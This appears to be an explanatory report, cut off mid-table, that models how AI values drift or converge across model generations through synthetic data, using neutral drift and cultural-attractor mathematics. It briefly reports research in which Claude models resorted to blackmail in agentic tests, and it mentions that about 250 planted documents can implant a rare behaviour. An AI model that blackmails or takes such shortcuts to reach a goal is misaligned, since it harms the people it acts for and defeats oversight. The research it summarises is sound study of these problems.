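# Cultural attractors and neutral drift as models of how AI values change across model generations

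## How values pass from one AI model to the next

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text, and earlier models now write a good part of that text. Earlier models also grade and rewrite the examples that teach newer ones how to behave. The values of AI models can therefore change from one generation to the next, somewhat as customs change when people copy one another. Two older ideas describe this kind of change. Neutral drift, which comes from population genetics, is random change in how common the alternatives are when nothing favours one over another. It happens because each generation learns from a finite sample. Attraction, which the anthropologist Dan Sperber proposed for human culture, is a pull from many starting points toward the same state, called an attractor.

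In this report, a model's value is a stable tendency to favour some outcomes, judgements or ways of acting. Researchers measure it by what the model writes or does across many prompts, and the definition doesn't require the model to feel or believe anything. A variant is one of the alternatives that can pass from one model to the next, such as one of two answers to a moral question. A generation is one round in which developers train a model on material that an earlier model produced or judged. A lineage is a sequence of models in which each learns from the one before. A lineage can include models from different companies, since a developer can train on text from a competitor's model.

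### From raw text to a chatbot

Developers build a language model in stages, each starting from the weights (the billions of adjustable numbers inside the model) that the previous stage produced. Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computing power. It adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting each next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. The K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence trained its largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens at this stage, and then on another 1.9 trillion that were more carefully chosen (*K2-Horizon*, 2026). The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but usually has no settled way of answering a user.

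To fine-tune a model on examples, developers collect prompts paired with the kind of answer they want, then continue next-token training on them, which makes such answers more likely. Most pipelines then add preference training, in which a person or another model compares candidate answers and training adjusts the weights to favor the preferred kind. Some developers first train a separate reward model, which scores answers to predict those comparisons. Others use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

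### Where an earlier model's output enters

The web is the least controlled channel. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million pages from 2019 to 2026 and corrected for the errors of the software that detects machine-written text. They estimate that about 24% of crawlable pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, and that the share has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025. It is lowest, at 11.6%, on the most heavily linked sites and highest, at 27.5%, on the least linked. These are shares of pages, and a page counts even if a model only edited it, so they don't measure how much of what a new model learns from the web is model-made. Developers also curate the training data, which means they choose what enters it. The K2 Team, for instance, sorted its web documents into quality tiers and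 built its training sets from the upper ones. Still, human text from the web has long served as reference data, which is material from a source that stays the same over the generations. An archived crawl from before 2022 would fit that description, but a fresh crawl no longer fits it very well.

Developers also deliberately use models to write training text. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) gives the usual reason, which is that computing power grows faster than the supply of high-quality human text. About 10 trillion of the tokens behind *K2-Horizon* are synthetic, a little under half of the 22 trillion that four of its six models trained on. Two models from other developers, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, wrote much of the synthetic text. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) likewise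 describes a mixture of curated web text and synthetic data for a model that trained on 17 trillion tokens.

Text written by one model can carry that model's habits into the training data of the next. When GPT-OSS-120B wrote programming exercises for the K2 Team, it ended 73% of them with "Good luck!", and the team had to strip the phrase out. A slight preference for tact over bluntness, spread over millions of documents, is much harder to find and delete than a repeated phrase. A trait can apparently pass on even when the text never mentions it. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments by Cloud and colleagues in which this happened. The K2 Team did not check most of its synthetic text for correctness, reasoning that a wrong answer amounts to a few mislabelled tokens among thousands of good ones. That seems reasonable for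 errors that fall in all directions, but it doesn't cover a leaning that recurs in every document, because the effects don't average out.

Roe and colleagues note that in preference training, earlier models may write the candidate answers or rank them. A model that ranks or filters can pass on its own blind spots, and Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Teaching Claude Why*. They wanted to stop Anthropic's Claude models from taking unethical shortcuts, such as blackmail, in tests where the model had tools and a strong goal. Training on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted a similar temptation cut the rate of bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%. Selecting transcripts by their preference model's scores worked even worse, and they suspect that the preference model was a poor judge of proper conduct in such situations.

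Finally, a developer can write principles down and have a model apply them. In an early version of this method, which Anthropic called Constitutional AI, a model criticised and revised its own answers using a list of principles, and AI feedback then evaluated outputs by the same list. The current document, *Claude's Constitution* by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), describes at length the character Anthropic intends Claude to have. Anthropic reports that Claude uses it to produce conversations, model answers and rankings for training future versions. Kutasov and colleagues show how much the results depend on the way a model applies the principles. For one dataset, Claude drafted scenarios in which a user faces an ethical dilemma, reviewed its drafts, answered them, and then rewrote each answer with the relevant part of the constitution at hand. A model trained on the rewritten answers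 misbehaved about 1% of the time, compared with 19% when the training answers had not been rewritten. So even if the wording of the principles stayed fixed for ten generations, their interpretation could shift, because each model that interprets them learned from the one before. The wording isn't entirely independent of the models either, since the constitution lists several Claude models among its authors.

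### Asking a model and watching it

Researchers infer a model's values from three kinds of evidence, which often conflict. In a survey, the model rates statements or picks options. In a free-text judgement, it advises someone or argues a case, and the researchers work out which values the advice favours. In a test of action, the model has tools, and the researchers look at what it does with them. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) compares survey answers with free text on the same scenarios. For each scenario, the model marks whether advice to the user should encourage or discourage each of ten basic human values. It then writes the advice immediately, and again after reasoning in steps.

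Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed numbers in *Knowing But Not Doing*. They gave ten leading models a standard psychological questionnaire about those same ten values, then 15,000 questions based on real dilemmas that people had posted on Reddit. Each question had four options, each standing for a different value. The two sets of answers gave value profiles that correlated at only about 0.32, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlation was 0.41 for 47 human participants, so people were not much more consistent. Huang and colleagues call the questionnaire values "declared" and the dilemma values "enacted", although choosing from four written options is still a kind of survey.

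*Value Leakage* (2026) compared models' stated preferences with their actions. The researchers told the models to send a small sum in bitcoin to various recipients, counted the attempts, and separately asked each model how much it liked the idea of donating to each recipient. Liking correlated with the number of attempts at 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Stated preferences are therefore rather loose evidence of how models act. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (2026) also studies actions, testing how models treat animal welfare when they have the authority to make purchases.

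The disagreement has several causes. One is that trivial rephrasing can move a model's answers a long way, as Van Clief and Kyritsopoulos (2025) stress in *The Ethics Engine*. They borrow a remedy from psychologists, which is to ask about the same thing in many ways and look at the average and the spread. Huang and colleagues found questionnaire scores several times more sensitive to phrasing than choices in dilemmas, and *Mind the Gap* (2026) attributes the size of the gap between stated and revealed preferences to how researchers elicit them. Another cause is training. According to Kutasov and colleagues, nearly all the training against harmful behaviour for the Claude 4 models consisted of chats without tools, which was good enough for chat but failed once the models could act. The dataset of ethical dilemmas above also contained no tool use, but its effects did carry over. Finally, a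 questionnaire lets a model endorse both honesty and kindness, whereas a dilemma makes it choose between them.

Comparing values across model generations requires the same prompts, the same scoring and enough repetitions to separate a shift in values from random variation in the answers. We would learn almost nothing about change by comparing a 2024 model's survey answers with the way a 2026 model booked a holiday.

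### Starting again or carrying on

A developer who trains a successor on a model's output chooses which weights the successor starts from. In restarted training, every generation starts from the same base weights. Roe and colleagues write this as M_j = FT(M_initial, D_j), where model j is made by fine-tuning (FT) the unchanged initial model on D_j, a dataset written by model j−1. Only the dataset passes between generations. In continued training, each generation starts from its predecessor's weights. In Roe and colleagues' DPO version, the predecessor M_{j−1} supplies both the starting weights and the preferred answers, while the original model supplies the rejected answers.

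A restarted learner begins every round with the same prior, meaning whatever leaning it has before it sees the data. It must learn a value afresh from a finite set of examples, and the prior fills in whatever those examples fail to convey. Under continued training, by contrast, a tendency can survive in the weights through a round whose data contain no trace of it, and a push in the same direction in the next round adds to it. In the DPO arrangement, each round also rewards answers for differing from the original model's, so successive rounds are likely to push in the same direction.

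Commercial models don't fit neatly into either category. A company that keeps updating a deployed model with new preference data is continuing, while one that pretrains a new model from scratch is restarting with a changed prior, because the new base model has learned from more recent web data.

### Ten lineages

The trade-off between candour and tact is a realistic example, since Anthropic names balancing honesty with compassion among the difficult cases its constitution addresses. In this example, ten lineages of models start out favouring candour in 60% of their answers and tact in the other 40%. In each generation, the new model learns from 100 of its predecessor's answers and reproduces their proportions of candour and tact.

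If only drift is at work, the 100 answers might contain 64 candid ones in one lineage and 55 in another. Each new model starts the next round from its own figure, so the lineages spread apart. After twenty generations, an invented but typical set of results would be 22, 38, 47, 52, 58, 64, 69, 75, 84 and 91%. The average is still 60%, and the last lineage became so candid only by chance.

Now suppose there is an attractor at 80%, perhaps because a reward model gives candid answers slightly higher scores up to that point, and each generation covers half of the remaining distance. Apart from sampling noise, all ten lineages go from 60% to 70%, then 75%, then 77.5%. A lineage starting at 95% would also converge toward 80%. Comparing lineages with different starting points is therefore a good way to tell the two processes apart, because the starting point continues to set the average under drift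 but stops mattering under attraction. Both processes can run at once. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, found that trained networks behave like random samplers with a measurable bias of their own.

### Homogenization, amplification and loss

People use "homogenization" to mean either that one model expresses a narrower range of variants (homogenization within a model) or that separate lineages become more alike (homogenization between models). In the example, two answers from the same model initially disagree about candour 48% of the time. In the drifting lineage that reached 91%, they disagree only 16% of the time, so that model has become more uniform, even though the ten lineages have moved apart. With an attractor at 50%, the lineages would become nearly identical while each model's answers grew slightly more varied. A finding of "homogenization"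 is therefore evidence for or against drift, depending on which sense the researcher meant.

Huang and colleagues found that the answers of ten models, five American and five Chinese, correlated with one another at 0.99 to 1.00 on the dilemmas, whereas correlations between pairs of people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. The study compared the models at only one moment, so it can't show whether they converged or were alike from the beginning. It also reveals very little about variety within any model, because the researchers set each one to give its most probable answer every time. Some of the contrast with people may be noise, since each person answered about 110 questions, while most of the models answered all 15,000 in five wordings.

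Amplification means that later generations express a variant more strongly or more often than the first did. In Roe and colleagues' test, another model scores how strongly the answers show a trait, on a scale up to 100. A run counts as amplification if, in the fourth cycle or any later one, its score is at least 15 points above the first trained model's. They call a fall in the score "decay" and a roughly constant score "maintenance". The 15-point margin guards against noise in the scoring but not against drift. By a similar rule, three of the ten drifting lineages above would count as amplifying candour, although nothing in the process favoured it. A claim that training pushes a value upward therefore needs several lineages that rise together.

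Value loss is the disappearance of a variant from a lineage. It is unrelated to the "loss" that engineers minimise in training, which measures prediction error. Rare variants are the most likely to be lost, and in a lineage that learns only from itself, a lost variant can return only if the learner's own prior happens to reintroduce it. Loss is also the hardest of these outcomes to establish, because a variant that appears in none of 200 answers may still occur as often as about once in 70.

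## Neutral drift: change by random sampling

Ronald Fisher and Sewall Wright independently devised the standard model of neutral drift in the 1930s to describe how gene variants spread or die out by chance. The population stays the same size, and each generation consists of copies of randomly chosen members of the last. Blythe and McKane, in *Stochastic Models of Evolution in Genetics, Ecology and Linguistics*, compare it to a bag of coloured balls. Someone draws a ball at random, puts a copy of it in a new bag, returns the original, and repeats this until the new bag holds as many balls as the old one. Some balls are copied several times and others not at all, but no colour has an advantage.

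For language models, the balls are training examples and the colours are variants. Suppose a model gives the candid answer with probability p when candour and tact conflict. Its developers collect n independently generated answers, and the next model reproduces the sample's proportion of candid answers. The "population" is the set of examples that one model learns from, and n is its size.

### One generation

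Each of the n answers in the sample is candid with probability p, so the number of candid answers, K, follows the binomial distribution. The probability that K equals k is C(n,k) p^k (1 − p)^(n − k), where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n. The new model's share of candid answers is K/n.

The expected value of K is np, so the expected new share is np/n = p. The share therefore stays the same on average, however small the sample. Individual results vary around that average with variance p(1 − p)/n. At p = 60% and n = 200, the standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) is about 3.5 percentage points.

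A variant with share p is absent from any one answer with probability 1 − p, and from all n answers with probability (1 − p)^n. If it is absent from all n, the next model never produces it, and neither does any later model. With n = 200, a 2% variant vanishes in one step about 2% of the time and a 0.5% variant about 37% of the time. For rare variants the probability is close to e^(−np), so it depends mainly on np, the expected number of copies in the sample, which is four for the 2% variant and one for the 0.5% variant.

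### Many generations

Diversity, written H, is the probability that two random answers from the same model differ. With two variants it equals 2p(1 − p), which is 48% when p is 60%. To see how it changes, take two answers from the new model and trace each back to the training example it copies. With probability 1/n both copy the same example, so they agree. Otherwise they copy two separate examples, which the old model generated independently and which therefore differ with probability H_t, the old model's diversity. So H_(t+1) = (1 − 1/n)H_t, and after t generations

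H_t = H_0(1 − 1/n)^t.

Iglesias-Ramas, Lipani and Allen (2024) make the same argument for genes in *Population genetics*. Diversity halves in roughly 0.69n generations, or 139 generations for n = 200 and about 690,000 for n = 1,000,000.

Since diversity shrinks toward zero, one variant eventually takes over. Blythe and McKane work out the odds without following the process step by step. The candid share ends at either 100% or zero, so its expected final value equals the probability that it reaches 100%. The expected share never changes from its starting value, p, so that probability must also be p. A lineage that starts at 60% candour has a 60% chance of ending up entirely candid. A variant that starts at 2% takes over in one lineage out of fifty on average, even though it is no better than the others.

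In *Structural Drift*, Crutchfield and Whalen (2012) compare a chain of learners to someone who flips a biased coin, estimates the bias from the flips, and then flips a coin with the estimated bias. They quote formulas by the geneticists Motoo Kimura and Tomoko Ohta for how long a variant takes to take over or disappear. Rewritten for n examples and a variant with starting share p, the formulas give an average of −2n(1 − p)ln(1 − p)/p generations for a variant that takes over and −2np ln(p)/(1 − p) for one that disappears. For the 2% variant at n = 200, the averages are nearly 400 generations for takeover and about 32 for loss, though roughly half of all lineages lose the variant within ten generations.

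| Examples sampled (n) | Typical one-step change in a 60% variant | Chance that a 2% variant vanishes in one step | Chance for a 0.5% variant | Chance for a 0.01% variant | Generations until diversity halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3.5 points | 1.8% | 37% | 98% | 139 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | practically zero | practically zero | 37% | 6,900 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05 points | practically zero | practically zero | practically zero | 690,000 |

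The sample size in the middle row is about that of the dataset of resisted temptations that Kutasov and colleagues used. Over ten generations at that size, a variant with a frequency of 60% would typically move by about 1.5 percentage points. Sampling alone can eliminate rare values, but it barely changes the frequency of common ones unless the samples are small. If a common value shifts by 20 points in three generations of large and varied datasets, we should look for another cause.

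### Narrower lineages, further apart

The same sampling that makes each lineage more uniform also makes the lineages differ from one another. If many lineages start at the same share p, the variance of their shares after t generations is p(1 − p)[1 − (1 − 1/n)^t]. For the ten lineages in the earlier example, with 100 answers a round, this predicts a standard deviation of 21 points after twenty generations. Two answers from the same model would then disagree 39% of the time on average, down from 48%. Two answers from different lineages would still disagree 48% of the time, even after a thousand generations. Drift turns diversity within models into differences between them, so someone who always consults the same model gets a narrower range of answers, but someone who consults many models does not.

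Iglesias-Ramas and colleagues show this in simulations that begin with two equally common variants. With a population of 10, every run ended with a single variant, and each variant survived in about half the runs. With a population of 100, only some runs ended with a single variant, and with larger populations none did.

### What n should count

A training set may hold a million examples, of which only 500 involve a conflict between candour and tact. For that value, n is closer to 500, unless the model also learns the value from examples that don't mention it.

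The examples may also not be independent. Blythe and McKane explain that geneticists often keep the simple model but replace the actual population size with an effective one, the size at which an ideal population would drift equally fast. Survey statisticians make a similar correction. If answers come in groups of k, and answers within a group have a correlation of r, then n answers carry about as much information as n/(1 + (k − 1)r) independent ones. For example, 10,000 answers, 50 for each of 200 scenarios, are equivalent to about 1,700 independent answers if the correlation is 0.1, and to 200 if all the answers to a scenario agree. In the extreme case, an engineer happens to write "be kind" into the prompt that generates the whole dataset. That one decision affects every example, so its effective sample size is one, however many examples there are.

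Correlation between examples can also prevent drift. Crutchfield and Whalen consider learners that track the order of examples. In one case, two symbols strictly alternate. Each learner recovers the alternation exactly from any long enough sample, so both symbols keep a share of one half indefinitely. A chain of learners that started from independent flips of a fair coin would eventually drift to all heads or all tails.

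Whether a variant survives anywhere also depends on the number of lineages. Suppose a variant starts at 20% in several separate lineages, and drift continues until each lineage has either lost it or adopted it entirely. With five lineages, the chance that it takes over none of them is 0.8^5, or 33%. With fifty, the chance is about 1 in 70,000. This is the one-step loss formula with lineages in place of examples. But lineages that learn from the same teacher aren't fully separate, since an accident in the teacher's output reaches all of them. The K2 Team took much of its synthetic text from just two models, and if many developers did the same, the effective number of lineages would be much smaller than the number of companies.

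### Neutral models of culture

In 1981 Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman applied the mathematics of population genetics, including drift, to culture. Surnames are a natural example of drift, because children usually inherit them regardless of merit. In *Random drift and culture change* (2004), Bentley, Hahn and Shennan argued that the same reasoning also applies to many things people choose.

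In their model, each of N people at each time step either invents a new variant, with a small probability μ, or copies a randomly chosen person from the previous step. Drift removes variants while invention adds new ones, and the distribution settles into many rare variants and a few very popular ones. Its steepness depends on Nμ, the average number of inventions per step. Nobody can predict which variants will become popular. Among variants that appeared at about the same time, the average frequency stays constant while the spread around it grows with age.

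Bentley and colleagues found this pattern in a sample of 6.3 million Americans' first names from the 1990 census, and in decorative motifs on pottery from a German valley that early farmers occupied for some 400 years. The census listed 4,275 female first names and 1,219 male ones, which implies that more names are invented for girls and that the pattern for girls' names should be steeper. The model made the modest prediction that the steepness would differ by 0.13 between the sexes, and the difference in earlier records of baby names was 0.14. Patent citations fitted the model less well, because the pattern held only for patents with more than about ten citations and was too steep for their simulations to reproduce. They suggested that legal rules on which patents an applicant must cite were interfering. They still described patent citations as "largely" drift, which seems to overstate the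 evidence.

A good fit is fairly weak evidence for drift because, as they acknowledge, models in which selection favours different variants at different times can look just like it. Kandler and Shennan (2013) later found that neutral change did not adequately describe pottery decoration in early Neolithic Central Europe. The more durable part of the 2004 argument is that drift makes a good null hypothesis, the explanation to rule out before claiming anything more interesting, because it has few adjustable numbers and makes definite predictions.

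Bentley and colleagues use "neutral" to mean that the variants in circulation have no advantage over one another, not that any imaginable variant would do equally well. Parents might choose between Emma and Olivia more or less at random and still never consider a word like "invoice" as a name. A model's candid and tactful answers could similarly be neutral relative to each other even though its developers would quickly remove an insulting one. Drift in AI values only requires developers to be indifferent among the alternatives they let through, not to values in general.

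### Drift in recycled text

Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, applies the Wright-Fisher model to public text that language models partly write and later learn from. In each generation, a fraction α of the text gives way to M new tokens from a model trained on the current text. Let p be the share of some minority vocabulary, and K the number of its tokens in the new batch. The first part of Riis's Theorem 1 starts from the equation

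p_(t+1) = (1 − α)p_t + αK/M.

The expected share again stays the same. The variance of one step is α²p(1 − p)/M, and the chance that the new batch contains none of the vocabulary is (1 − p)^M. When α = 1, all the text is new and this is the Wright-Fisher model. When α = 0.1, the vocabulary loses only a tenth of its share if the new batch contains none of it, because the other nine tenths of the text is old and still contains it.

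Keeping old text mostly spreads the same drift over more generations. Suppose the corpus (the whole body of text) stays at C tokens, so that M = αC. The variance per generation is then αp(1 − p)/C, but replacing an amount of text equal to the whole corpus takes 1/α generations. The variance over that period is about p(1 − p)/C, the same as from replacing everything at once.

The second part of the theorem covers the limit of an infinitely large corpus, where sampling adds no randomness. Riis uses n-gram models, which predict each word from a fixed number of preceding words by counting what followed them in the text. In this limit, any internally consistent set of such counts reproduces itself exactly. Riis shows that these stable states form a continuous family, whose corners are texts that repeat one cycle forever, such as "ababab". With an alphabet of two symbols and sequences of three,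 the family has four dimensions and six corners. Riis calls these states attractors, but they don't draw different starting points together as Sperber's attractors do, so two lineages that begin with different stable statistics stay different.

Riis also ran the process on Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction for ten generations, with 120,000 new tokens in each. Rare sequences of words disappeared, the model fell back on shorter contexts, and the text became more generic. A word often survives after the unusual phrase containing it is lost. Values might erode in a similar way, so that a model could keep a common rule, such as telling the truth, but lose the rare exceptions it used to make. This is only an analogy, since Riis doesn't claim that modern language models behave like n-gram models. His theorem on selection, which covers text that people or software filter before publication, gives quite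 different results.

### Adding reference data

If drift removes variety, adding some reference data in every round should help, and Gilestro calculates how much. In his inheritance model, each AI model learns from n examples produced by its predecessor and m reference examples. The m reference examples correspond to immigrants in population genetics.

When m is much smaller than n, the result takes only a few lines to derive. Sampling removes about H/n of the diversity per generation. Meanwhile, a random pair of training examples has a chance of about 2m/n of including at least one from the reference source. Once the lineage's average shares match the source's, such a pair differs with probability H*, the source's own diversity. The change per generation is therefore about

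−H/n + (2m/n)(H* − H).

Setting this to zero gives H = H* × 2m/(2m + 1). The sample size n cancels because a larger n slows the drift and dilutes the reference data in the same proportion. The exact expression for any m and n is H* × m(2n + m − 1)/(n + 2nm + m²), which Gilestro's simulations matched to within 0.5%. Gilestro says Claude models wrote the code and the first draft of the paper, but this formula is easy to check by hand.

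One reference example per generation preserves two thirds of the source's diversity, and ten preserve 95%, whether the inherited sample is 200 or two million. Diversity therefore depends on m, the number of reference examples per generation, and not on their share of the sample. Biologists know this as the rule of one migrant per generation. The same expression describes invention in Bentley and colleagues' model, with the number of new variants per step in place of m. Diversity rises smoothly with m, so there is no threshold below which a lineage suddenly collapses.

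The formula describes the level at which a lineage eventually settles, which it approaches over roughly n/(2m + 1) generations. With ten reference examples, that is about ten generations when n = 200, but nearly 48,000 when n is a million. The share of reference data also affects how quickly a value that has already drifted can recover. In each round, a variant's expected frequency moves a fraction m/(n + m) of the remaining distance toward its frequency in the source. Ten reference examples cover almost 5% of that distance when n = 200, and 0.001% when n is a million. A developer who wants to bring a model back toward human opinion within three generations therefore needs reference data to be a large share of the training set, even if a handful of examples could maintain variety in the very long run.

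A rare variant can also disappear while overall diversity appears high. A variant with frequency p in the source appears at least once among m reference examples with probability about 1 − e^(−mp). If m = 1/p, that is only 63%. A moral view that appears in one human document out of ten thousand therefore needs about ten thousand reference documents in every generation, and more for safety, since a single copy can still be lost in the next round of sampling. Gilestro connects this to earlier work in which about 250 planted documents were enough to teach a rare behaviour to models of very different sizes, although the larger models saw far more other text.

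Reference data preserves rare items better when it focuses on their topic. Gilestro divided 1,000 items into ten topics and compared two ways of allocating the same amount of reference data. Drawing it all from a single topic kept about half of that topic's rare items alive, while spreading it over all ten kept 7%. A general archive of human writing may therefore do little to preserve, say, uncommon views on the treatment of insects. The source must also stay independent of the lineage. In another simulation, the population's own depleted output became the new reference, and the population never recovered what it had lost, whatever reference data it received afterwards.

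### Where trained networks depart from the model

The Wright-Fisher model assumes that a learner copies the frequencies in its sample exactly. Real networks generalise from their examples, so they can give some probability to a variant they never saw in training, and a lost variant can return. Gilestro found that some networks spread probability in this way, while others concentrated it on common variants. Restarted training also adds a bias toward the prior.

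The method of generating text can also break neutrality. Developers often set a model's "temperature" below 1, which makes likely continuations even more likely. If a single word decides between a candid and a tactful answer, a model that chooses candour 60% of the time at a temperature of 1 does so about 64% of the time at 0.7. A successor that copies those answers starts from 64%, and the same setting raises the share again. If the developer always takes the most probable answer, the share rises from 60% to 100% in one step. Filters and reward models break neutrality as well.

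Another assumption is that variants are separate items, like words. Yoon, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning*, point out that this suits vocabulary better than images, where the possibilities are nearly continuous and no combination is ever strictly gone. Candour also comes in degrees, but the mathematics carries over quite well. If each learner fits a bell curve to n measurements of how candid its predecessor's answers were, the curve's expected variance is multiplied by the same factor of 1 − 1/n each generation, while its centre wanders at random. Yoon and colleagues found that when they retrained image models on the models' own output, features of the images instead moved steadily in one direction, which depended on how strongly the generator had to follow its prompt. They could model the change as selection, in which only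 part of each generation's range passes on.

Even a slight bias of this kind can soon outweigh drift, because the shift from bias grows in proportion to the number of generations, while the spread from drift grows only with its square root. With 10,000 independent examples per generation, drift moves a variant with a 60% share by about half a percentage point in one generation and 1.5 points in ten. A bias of half a point per generation would be hard to notice after one generation, but after ten it would have moved the variant by five points, in the same direction in every lineage.

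## Attraction and transmission biases: change with a direction

A value can shift steadily in one direction because learners all alter what they learn in the same way, or because choices favour some teachers or answers over others. Two groups of researchers have studied these causes in human culture. Dan Sperber and his collaborators, mostly anthropologists and psychologists, have concentrated on how people alter ideas as they learn them. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who adapted the mathematics of population genetics in *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985), concentrated on which ideas people adopt and whom they copy. The two groups have argued since the 1990s about how much their theories differ.

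### Reconstruction instead of copying

*Anthropology and psychology* (Sperber, 1985) proposed an "epidemiology of representations", a study of how ideas spread through populations. The comparison with disease doesn't imply that ideas multiply by copying, as germs do. *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?* (Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber, 2014) likens some habits to contagious laughter, where hearing someone laugh sets off an ability the hearer already had. In another of the paper's examples, a student takes notes from a lecturer who misspells a word. A faithful copyist would pass the mistake on to anyone who borrowed the notes, but most students know the word and write it correctly instead of copying, so the right spelling survives.

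Stories can persist in the same way. Acerbi and Mesoudi (2015), in *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?*, give the example of Cinderella. Hardly anyone retells it word for word, but the pumpkin coach and the wicked stepmother keep coming back, perhaps because they are especially memorable. People do sometimes copy closely. A child learning to tie her shoes had better follow each step, whereas an experienced cook adapts a new recipe to his own taste. Sperber and Claidière (2008), in *Defining and explaining culture*, accept that learning always involves some copying and some adapting.

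An attractor exists when the alterations tend to go in the same direction. Children hear the word "red" applied to many shades, but human colour vision makes one region of the spectrum stand out, and children's idea of a typical red moves toward it. Since colour vision varies little between people, the meaning stays stable. Colour vision doesn't make "crimson" or "indigo" stand out in this way, so speakers differ more over what they mean, unless something in their surroundings, such as indigo-dyed cloth, fixes the meaning. Scott-Phillips and colleagues (2018) draw the general pattern as a cloud of crosses that moves toward one point over several time steps and then stays around it, though no cross has to be a copy of an earlier one.

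Sperber described attraction in human culture, but it has a clear counterpart in restarted training, where every generation fills the gaps in its examples from the same prior.

### A constant pull

The simplest formula for attraction is

x' = x* + s(x − x*).

Here x is a variant's current share, x* is the attractor, and x' is the share one generation later. The number s is the fraction of the distance to x* that remains after one generation, so the attraction strength is 1 − s. In the earlier example of candour and tact, x* was 80% and s was 0.5.

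After t generations the share is x* + s^t(x_0 − x*), where x_0 is the starting share. Two lineages that start 20 points apart are therefore 20 × s^t points apart after t generations, wherever the attractor is. With a strength of only 10% (s = 0.9), the gap shrinks to 7 points in ten generations and 2.4 in twenty, and it approaches zero over time.

This kind of pull can occur even if nobody prefers the value it leads to. Henrich and Boyd (2002), in *On Modeling Cognition and Culture*, consider two beliefs, A and B, and learners who misread another person's belief with probability u. If a share q of people hold A, the next generation's share is q(1 − u) + (1 − q)u, or u + (1 − 2u)q, which is linear attraction toward 50% with s equal to 1 − 2u. When a fifth of all readings are wrong, a belief held by 80% of people falls to 68%, then 61%, then 56%. Mistakes that are equally likely in both directions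 still make the more common belief less common, because there are more copies of it to misread. An AI grader that mislabelled candid and tactful answers at the same rate would likewise make a mostly candid model less candid.

### Boyd and Richerson's biases

Boyd and Richerson distinguished several ways social learning can favour some variants over others. They wrote about people, but most of their categories have fairly clear counterparts in AI training.

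In **guided variation**, people copy someone at random, improve what they copied through trial and error or reasoning, and pass on the result. If everyone moves the same fraction of the way toward the same best answer, this is linear attraction again. The closest match in AI is a model that first learns from its predecessor's answers and then goes through reinforcement learning, where it tries its own answers and training strengthens those that score well. But trial and error doesn't always lead people to the same answer. Acerbi and Mesoudi describe prehistoric arrowheads from California that vary a great deal, which archaeologists attribute to each maker adjusting the design independently.

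**Content bias**, which Boyd and Richerson first called direct bias, means that people compare the available variants and adopt some more readily than others because of what they are. Suppose a candid answer is 1 + a times as likely as a tactful one to enter the next training set. The share of candour, p, then becomes

p' = p(1 + a)/(1 + ap).

If candour has an advantage a over tact, its odds against tact are multiplied by 1 + a in every generation. An advantage of 10% takes candour from 60% to 62.3% in one generation. A filter that discards some kinds of answers more often than others can create such an advantage.

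The effect of selection depends on how much variety there is to choose from. A 10% advantage adds 2.4 points to a variant at 50%, 0.1 points to one at 1%, and nothing to one that has disappeared. Acerbi and Mesoudi point out that guided variation doesn't have this limitation. A 10% pull toward 80% adds 7.9 points to a variant at 1% and 8 to one that nobody uses. So a filter can't bring back a value that the model never expresses, but a process that rewrites answers can. Kutasov and colleagues tried both on Claude, selecting some transcripts by their scores and having other answers rewritten using the constitution.

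**Conformist bias** is a disproportionate tendency to adopt whatever is most common. Suppose each learner consults three people at random and does what at least two of them do. The chance that at least two are candid is 3p²(1 − p) + p³, which rearranges to p + p(1 − p)(2p − 1). If only a fraction D of learners follow this rule and the others copy one person at random, the result is Boyd and Richerson's formula,

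p' = p + D p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

With D = 0.3, a variant at 60% rises by 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.2, or 1.4 points, to 61.4%. A variant at 40% falls by the same amount, to 38.6%, because 2p − 1 is negative when p is below one half. A variant at exactly 50% stays there, because 2p − 1 is zero.

A developer who samples several answers to each question and trains only on the most common one applies this rule almost literally. A low temperature has a similar effect. In the earlier example, a setting of 0.7 raised candour from 60% to 64%. If candour started at 40%, the same setting would lower it to 36%, an effect nearly three times as strong as conformity with D = 0.3.

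**Model-based bias** concerns the source, or "model", which in this literature means a person whom others copy. Its best-known form is prestige bias, the tendency to learn from successful or admired people. Henrich and Boyd consider a variant whose holders are twice as successful as everyone else, in a population where people choose whom to copy in proportion to success. If people copied accurately, the ratio of holders to non-holders would double each round, and the variant would go from 1% to over half the population in seven rounds.

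When learners draw on several sources, the expected share of a variant is a weighted average of its shares in those sources. If one AI model writes 70% of a training set and is candid half the time, and others write the rest and are candid 80% of the time, the new model starts out candid 59% of the time. The K2 Team relied on two outside models for much of its synthetic text, which gave those models a heavy weight. Henrich and Boyd's account of hunters suggests how values might be copied along with skill. Learners look at how much a hunter brings home, but they acquire his ideas about arrows and how long to chase an animal, and an idea spreads to the extent that it is associated with success. A developer who picks a teacher model for its results on programming tests also gets its manner of responding. When there are only a few teachers to choose from, the connection between skill and manner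 may be accidental.

### What happens to the starting point

The table shows two lineages, one candid in 40% of its answers and the other in 60%, under three of these processes. It leaves out sampling noise.

| Process | Start | After 1 generation | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attraction to 80%, strength 10% | 40% | 44% | 66% | 75% |
| | 60% | 62% | 73% | 78% |
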